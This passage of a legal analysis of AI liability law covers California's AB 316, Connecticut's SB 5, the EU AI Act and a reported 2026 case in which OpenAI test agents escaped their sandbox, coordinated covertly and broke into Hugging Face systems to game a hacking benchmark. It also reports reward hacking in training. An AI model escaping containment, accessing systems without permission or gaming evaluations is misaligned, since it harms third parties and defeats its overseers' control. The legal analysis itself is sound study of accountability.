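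### California's AB 316, clause by clause

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It has three clauses, and Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

Clause (a) of Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual surroundings. This covers chatbots, credit models and AI agents. Hand-written software that follows fixed rules, such as Knight Capital's, may not "infer" anything, but a company would be unlikely to succeed in blaming such a program.

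Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill as introduced covered only those who developed or used the AI, so a company that adapted someone else's model might have argued that it did neither. The clause does not create a new right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for liability.

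According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, clause (c) still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" (c)(1), and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity" (c)(2). The original bill had no clause (c).

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent deletes a supplier's records. The supplier sues for negligence.

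| The company's argument | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The AI agent decided by itself to delete the records | Barred by clause (b) |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the records | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| No reasonable company would have expected an agent to delete anything | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The supplier's contractor gave the agent a password it should not have had | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
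| The AI agent itself deserves 60% of the blame | Probably barred, because an AI system is not a legal person |

The first and third arguments differ little. A company that may not argue that the AI acted alone may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and will often use the same facts to prove it. A suit over agents like OpenAI's would therefore depend largely on foreseeability. The wording of (c)(1) is somewhat confusing, because defendants normally have to prove affirmative defenses, while plaintiffs have to prove causation and foreseeability in a negligence case. The clause probably just means that the ordinary rules on causation and foreseeability still apply.

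Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* fairly calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The clause prevents a company from presenting the AI as an independent wrongdoer. It has the most effect when liability does not depend on foreseeability. In negligence cases, it mostly forces companies to argue about their own precautions and expectations.

### Connecticut's rule for employers

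Connecticut's legislature gave final approval to Senate Bill 5, a much broader law on AI and online safety, on May 1, 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Its rule on defenses covers only employment. An employer that uses automated technology in a way that discriminates cannot cite its use of the technology as a defense, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis of the April version (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*, describes the approved bill the same way and reports that its parts take effect in stages from October 1, 2026, the date Mills gives for the rule on defenses.

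California's statute covers all kinds of harm and everyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Connecticut's rule covers fewer cases but rules out a broader excuse. Under it, an employer can't escape liability by saying it relied on ordinary software and had no reason to think the software was biased, even if it never claims the software acted autonomously.

The business group CBIA opposed the rule. Its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* warns that the law could penalize employers for using "common, lawful tools". That overstates the effect, because an applicant still has to prove discrimination. But a small employer may be unable to inspect its vendor's model, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law does not require vendors or employers to audit these tools for bias. Such an employer could be liable for a disparity it had no practical way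 to discover.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties, and companies have 60 days to correct violations, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. The law also extends Connecticut's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated hiring tools, so applicants should be able to use the rule on defenses in ordinary discrimination cases.

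### Is an unplanned strategy a private detour?

If courts treated AI agents like employees, companies might try employers' usual defense, that the worker was acting outside the job. A delivery company is liable if its driver hits someone on the way to a customer. It usually isn't liable if the driver has taken the van to visit a friend in another city, because the trip has nothing to do with the job. A company could similarly argue that an AI agent was acting outside its job when it did something nobody planned.

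This would rarely work when the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Co.*, an English case from 1862, a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had expressly forbidden such driving but was still liable, because the driver was doing his job. An AI agent that breaks into a computer to complete its task is in much the same position. OpenAI's statement that its agents were "hyperfocused" on a testing goal would therefore undermine any claim that they were on a detour. Lin focuses on the function delegated, not on how the legal agent performs it, which supports the same conclusion.

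The cryptocurrency mining that an Alibaba agent began during training, without anyone asking it to, is a better candidate for an act that is not the company's own. An employee who did this on an office computer would probably be acting for personal gain. But an AI agent has no wages, friends or free time, so it is hard to say what would count as a private purpose. The agent was also using the company's computers throughout. And someone injured by an employee driving on a personal detour can at least sue the driver. If the law freed the company whenever its AI agent did something of no use to the company, victims of the agent's strangest acts would have nobody to sue.

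Some American courts already hold employers liable for harm an employee caused without meaning to serve the employer. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship, which was under repair in a drydock, opened the dock's valves and damaged both the ship and the dock. Although he was not trying to help the Coast Guard, the court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. By that reasoning, a company that runs AI agents with internet access would be liable for their intrusions even if those intrusions served no purpose the company had set.

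In California, clause (b) would probably bar the detour argument, because it is close to saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company might reply that it is not raising a defense, since plaintiffs normally have to prove that an employee was acting within the scope of the job. If a court accepted this reply, the company could in effect still use the autonomy defense.

The comparison with employees is also difficult because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and an AI system has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to ask whether the conduct would have been wrong if a person had done it. That question is easy to answer for a break-in but much harder for a credit model, because a loan officer who made any one of the model's decisions might have done nothing wrong.

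## The view that duties should be set before harm occurs: the EU AI Act and US state laws

A legislature can decide in advance what companies must do and penalize those that fail to do it. A driver who runs a red light breaks the law even if the crossing is empty, and nobody has to ask what the driver intended. The SEC's case against Knight Capital was similar, because a rule already required brokers to control their automated trading. Newer laws require companies to test, document and monitor AI systems. A company breaks these laws by failing in one of those duties, so an authority usually doesn't have to prove that anyone meant harm and can often act before anyone gets hurt.

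Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules set before harm occurs work better than lawsuits when the victims are unlikely to sue, or when the harm is too large for the company to pay for. Lawsuits work better when the company knows much more than the regulator about its risks. Credit scoring is a good candidate for regulation, since few rejected applicants learn that they might have a claim. Advanced AI models are a harder case, because a disaster could cost more than the developer owns, but the developer also understands its models much better than any official does.

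### A bank that buys a credit-scoring system

The most ambitious of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a French bank buys such a system from a software vendor, the vendor is the "provider" under the Act and the bank is the "deployer". Their duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, after the EU postponed them in July 2026.

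| Subject | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep the assessment up to date |
| Data quality | Use suitable data and examine it for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination |
| Logging | Build the system so that it automatically records what it does |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that the bank's staff can understand, override and stop it |
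| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and protect the system against errors and attacks |

The law firm CMS explains that the vendor's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. In the earlier invented example, a model assessed men and women by the same credit histories, and women's approval rate was 15 percentage points lower. The vendor would have to look for such a gap. But the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so whether the gap is unlawful still depends on other laws.

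The duty to examine still matters because, under the Act, unlike in a negligence case, skipping the examination can cost the vendor money even if it would have found nothing wrong.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the examination easier. Vendors could already use sensitive data, such as data on race or health, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers such as the bank, though the bank does not have to run such checks. Both vendors and deployers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

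The duty to manage risks covers only known and reasonably foreseeable ones, but the vendor must also collect evidence after the sale and revise its assessment. A behavior that nobody foresaw in the system's first month can therefore become a known risk the next month, and the duty then covers it.

The vendor judges for itself whether it has met these requirements. Among the listed high-risk uses, only certain biometric systems may need to be assessed by an outside body.

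The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The staff who oversee the system must have the training and authority to do so, which addresses the "nominal responsibility" that *No One to Blame* describes. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and alert the vendor and the authorities. It must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

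As a concession to banks, the Act treats a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance as meeting its duty to monitor the system. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but many of those rules exist to keep banks solvent and may do little for a rejected applicant.

### When the bank becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a bank takes over the provider's duties from its vendor if it puts its own name on the vendor's system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to decide on loans. Apple's name on the Apple Card would probably not have made Apple responsible for these duties, because the rule concerns the name on the AI system.

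A modification is "substantial" if the vendor did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Suppose the bank retrains the model every month on its own customers' data. If the vendor planned for this and assessed it, the vendor remains the provider. If the bank does it on its own initiative and the model becomes less accurate for women, the bank may be responsible for the design of a model it did not build. This distinction matters because AI systems change often. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on it, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

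A vendor that loses its status as provider must still help the bank. The Omnibus spells out that this help includes documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, and it makes refusal punishable by a fine. But a vendor does not have this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. That sentence would warn the bank, but the bank's applicants would depend on the bank as provider, even though it knows little about the system.

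### Explanations, incident reports and fines

When Jamie Heinemeier Hansson asked about her Apple Card limit, the company's representatives blamed the algorithm. The AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them significantly and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A low limit on one credit card might not qualify, though a refused mortgage probably would.

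European applicants already have a similar right under data protection law if a decision is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer, who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had actually used her data. The AI Act's right is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a bank employee takes the final step.

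Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a credit model could therefore be reportable even if no applicant had complained. But the provider has to recognize the discrimination, and it may think a disparity is justified when a court could find it unlawful.

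A breach of the main duties can cost the vendor or the bank up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. If the vendor is one of these and has a turnover of €120 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. Suppose proper bias testing would cost it €200,000. The threat of the maximum fine would justify that expense if the chance of getting caught was above 1.3% under the old limit, or above 5.6% under the new one. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may worry a small vendor more than the fine.

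Authorities must still consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, and courts may decide that a breach that was neither cannot be fined. The Court of Justice interpreted a similar list of factors in the EU's data protection law that way in 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. An authority might then have to show that the vendor was at fault in breaching its duty, for example by being careless about testing, but it would not have to show that the vendor could have predicted who would lose a loan.

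### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The European Commission had argued for more time because Europe's standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards on how companies can comply. The dates below are from the Omnibus and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

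| Rule | Start date | In effect on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The original list of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Yes, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and labeling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
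| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | December 2, 2027 | No, postponed from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | No, postponed from August 2, 2027 |

Incident reporting for high-risk systems is still due to start on its original date, August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The right to an explanation also keeps that date. Both apply only once a system is classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed that classification, so they probably have little effect on credit scoring before December 2027.

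Some credit models may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. The Act will cover a system already on the market on that date only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. This spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it also rewards them for launching early and leaving old models unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

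### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, already apply. These models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

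Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers of these models must evaluate them, which includes trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If it were, companies would have a strong reason not to report incidents.

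A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must analyze: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

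The code connects loss of control with models that deceive people, seek power, resist changes to their goals or improve themselves. It also directs developers to consider whether a model tends to disregard the legal duties a person would have in its place. Breaking into another company's computers to do better on a test is an obvious example. Under the code, developers must therefore plan for behavior that nobody asked for, so a signatory would find it hard to say later that such behavior was unimaginable.

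Signatories to the code may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must check this throughout the model's life. Pistillo (2025) also notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. The main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge them.

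The Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For these fines, the Act expressly requires the breach to be intentional or negligent. The Commission would have to show, for example, that a developer carelessly skipped an evaluation, but not that anyone foresaw the attack that followed.

### The exclusion for research and testing

The Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. It also excludes systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. The reason given in the recitals, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Exempting development makes sense for a credit model, which can't refuse anyone a loan until it is in use, but less sense for an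 AI agent that can escape its test environment and do harm before release.

The models in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Act's exclusion would probably cover a test of the unreleased model. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI's duties for that model applied during the test, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, after the attack.

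A company may also use an unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code or training the next model. Pistillo argues that this generally counts as putting an AI system into service, so the Act applies unless the system's only purpose is scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled experiments as scientific research and scaling up production as product development. By this analogy, studying a small model to understand deception would be exempt, but using a powerful one to build the next product would not.

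The European Commission's position in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this. A model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. Pistillo still calls the question open because the Act never explicitly mentions this kind of internal use. Developers often use their most capable models internally before release, so the answer could decide whether the Act covers some of the most serious risks in time.

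### Why victims cannot claim compensation under the Act

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It sets duties for companies before and after they sell a system, and authorities enforce them. A rejected loan applicant can complain to an authority, but she cannot sue the bank for damages under the Act. Any fine goes to public funds. By contrast, the EU's data protection law entitles people to compensation when a company breaks its rules and harms them.

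The Commission meant to leave compensation to separate laws, and the Act leaves existing claims intact. But the Commission withdrew its proposal for one of those laws, the AI Liability Directive, and the new Product Liability Directive does not cover an unfair refusal of credit. In some countries, people can sue over a breach of a law that exists to protect them. Courts there would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties protect individual applicants or only the general public.

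Enforcement therefore depends on authorities having the staff and will to investigate. Public enforcement suits harms too small or scattered for anyone to sue over, but it does little for someone who has suffered a large loss.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers rather than at uses such as credit scoring. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Such a risk can come from a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so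 the law applies even if nobody intended the attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California. Both limits are much smaller than the EU's 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

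Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. The audit requirement could be the most important difference between the three laws, because an auditor can check before an accident happens whether a company follows its plan.

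The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Missing the deadline would not itself be illegal.

### Did SB 53 cover the July attack?

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the attack. In its reading, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law is still strong but that the work is not finished.

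KQED's reading leaves out part of the statute. Developers must also report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody is injured. The exclusion in this category covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. California could argue that agents that escaped their test environment had subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, or that it had switched off the safety filters to see what the models would do. The argument for a duty to report is plausible, but it depends heavily on what "deceptive" means.

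Europe's threshold is much lower. Under the AI Act, serious harm to property counts as a serious incident even if the loss is less than a billion dollars. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

SB 53 could also apply to the attack even if OpenAI had no duty to report it. Pistillo points out that the law requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If OpenAI's published plan promised safeguards that the test lacked, OpenAI would have breached the law by failing to follow its plan.

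An earlier dispute shows how hard that can be to prove. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its plan's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

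### Paperwork and outdated rules

Critics say such laws produce documents without making AI safer. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company has to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that can be fined for breaking its plan has a reason to write a vague one, or to weaken it before a difficult release. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers.

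Supporters of these duties reply that documents are often the only way to find out what a company did. New York could question Goldman Sachs about individual credit decisions because the bank had records of them. A log or a test report also makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew about a problem. This argument works well for the duties to keep logs and test for bias, because they leave evidence that an outsider can check. It is weaker for a safety plan that the company writes, interprets and revises by itself. The Illinois audits are a better answer for such plans than more disclosure.

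Another criticism is that the rules fall behind the technology. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems is organized by purpose, such as credit scoring or hiring, but an AI agent can do many jobs and may choose methods that its developer never listed. In the 2026 Omnibus, "Agentic AI" appears only among the "emerging" technologies in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The threshold of 10^25 operations is based on the amount of computing used in training, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The delayed standards are further evidence that regulators struggle to keep up.

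Legislators can reduce this problem by writing duties that do not name a technology. A duty to look for new risks and respond to them applies to an agent as well as to a chatbot. Officials can also revise a code of practice faster than legislators can amend a statute. But the broader the duty, the harder it is to prove a breach. An authority can easily show that a bank deleted its logs after two months, but to show that a developer did too little to prevent loss of control, it would need to establish what would have been enough, the same question courts face in negligence cases.

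## Whether an AI agent's unplanned strategy was foreseeable: the 2026 cases against OpenAI

Several of the views described so far lead to different conclusions when an AI system does something that surprises its own developer. Matthias would say that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Negligence law excuses the company only if a reasonable company would not have expected harm of this kind, and under strict liability the company usually pays either way. Nobody foresees every detail of an accident, so whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how much detail the law requires.

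### How much detail a defendant must foresee

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. In *Overseas Tankship v Morts Dock* (1961), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire. The operator should have expected the oil to foul the wharf, but it had no reason to know that this oil would burn on water, and fire is a different kind of damage from fouling.

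The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire later won their own case on different evidence. This time the judges found that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a slight chance of fire. They held that a reasonable person does not ignore even a slight risk if avoiding it costs nothing.

If a kind of harm was foreseeable, the defendant is not excused because it happened in an unexpected way. In Edinburgh, Post Office workers left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside, it fell into the hole, and the vapor exploded and burned him severely. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that nobody would have predicted an explosion, but it ruled for the boy because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

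English judges reached the opposite result a year later in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned a man nearby. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and so unforeseeable. It could equally have described the accident as burns from hot liquid, which were foreseeable. A judge can often make an accident foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it more or less precisely.

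Many American courts avoid some of this difficulty by asking which risks made the conduct careless. Under this "risk standard", which the American Law Institute adopted in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from those risks. For example, a man who hands a loaded shotgun to a child is liable if she shoots someone, but not if she drops it and breaks her toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made his conduct careless.

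California courts consider foreseeability more than once. The state Supreme Court explained in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986) that a judge deciding whether a duty exists considers whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm in question. The jury then considers the particular facts. Abungu recommends a similar approach for AI.

### What the agents did in July

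OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant them to work in a sealed environment without internet access. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' true ability.

The agents got onto the internet and found Hugging Face users' exposed login credentials. They had inferred that the company might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of its systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).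 An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI calls the actions "unintended" and a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

OpenAI let a small team from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, investigate on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring, while Hugging Face thought they were trying to get the answers. The difference matters little for foreseeability, because on either account the agents were looking for an unapproved way to do better on a test, a tendency that OpenAI's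 report calls "a common problem in training and evaluations".

By both OpenAI's version of events and California's, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and connected this with the break-in the next day and informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16. California gives a conflicting version, alleging that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

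### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

The agents had been testing their limits for two months. In early May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one of them an impossible task by asking it to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not open. The agent tried to get around the restrictions. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

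On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. Staff traced it to agents taking the hacking test and decided the test could continue. On July 5, after a software service the agents used had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

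OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Hindsight does make accidents look more predictable than they were, and a large research network probably produces many false alarms. But the decisions of June 27 and July 7 look risky even without hindsight, because on both dates people at OpenAI had evidence that agents were misusing the network and let the testing continue or restart.

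OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behavior. Sabin reports that in some training runs, agents received rewards after completing tasks by unintended methods. In one run, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got the reward for success.

### A nonprofit's suit under the computer crime law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not acted. LASST is seeking court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, not damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

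The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Section 502 also allows civil suits, but only by the owner or lessee of the computers or data. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the practice has caused them to lose money or property.

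LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack, which may be enough to let it sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission, though time spent on the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could answer that briefing people about AI risks is LASST's normal work.

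LASST also relies on AB 316, California's ban on the autonomy defense. The statute concerns AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face. LASST would have to persuade the court that the AI also harmed LASST by giving its staff extra work.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" but said the suit was "completely without merit". By early December, there seem to have been no reports of OpenAI's formal response in court.

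### Who "knowingly" broke in?

The hardest problem for LASST's claim under section 502 of California's Penal Code is that nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen the attack or been aware of it while it was happening. The code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows the act is illegal. Misunderstanding the law is therefore no defense for OpenAI, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI knew its agents were entering other people's computers.

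*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's best evidence may be the decision to restart the test on July 7. By then, some staff knew that agents had reached the internet in May, and responders knew about the takeover of the software service. But OpenAI had also blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Staff may have realized that agents could get out again without knowing that they were accessing someone else's systems. Under the Model Penal Code's levels of culpability, the restart looks more like recklessness than knowledge, and recklessness is not enough for the violations LASST alleges.

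Willful blindness is also difficult to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants are willfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A California court could use a different test, but carelessness would probably not satisfy it. LASST would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI thought agents were probably inside other people's computers and chose not to check. The staff who let the test continue in June may simply have misjudged what they saw.

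A court could instead combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach, because a company can then be treated as knowing something that no one in it understood. Even the combined knowledge of OpenAI's staff might not be enough if none of them had seen agents inside Hugging Face's systems.

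The agents themselves seem to have known much more. Citing METR, LASST alleges in its complaint that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If that counted as OpenAI's knowledge, LASST could easily prove its case. The law often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, and Gervais and Nay's proposal might allow a court to do something similar with an AI agent. But the Singapore judges in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew, and no established rule makes an AI agent's reasoning the knowledge of the company running it. Because section 502 is a criminal statute, a court that read "knowingly" this broadly in a civil case would also make it easier to convict people of a crime that no human knew about.

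AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted by themselves, but plaintiffs must still prove knowledge where a law requires it. Suppose a shopkeeper's dog carries off a neighbor's parcel, and the neighbor sues under a law against knowingly taking other people's property. If the shopkeeper may not argue that the dog acted by itself, the court can treat the taking as his, but the neighbor still has to prove that he knew about it. Similarly, OpenAI can accept full responsibility for what its agents did and still deny that anybody there knew they were doing it.

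One of the orders LASST requests has the same weakness. It would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers without authorization, including through its agents. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company and again nobody noticed, OpenAI might not have violated the order.

LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices are "unfair" looks more promising, because the Unfair Competition Law does not itself require knowledge or intent. Under one test California courts use, a judge weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness, which is similar to Learned Hand's formula. A judge who found the testing unfair could order specific safeguards, and omitting them would then violate the order.

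### California's suit for public nuisance and deception

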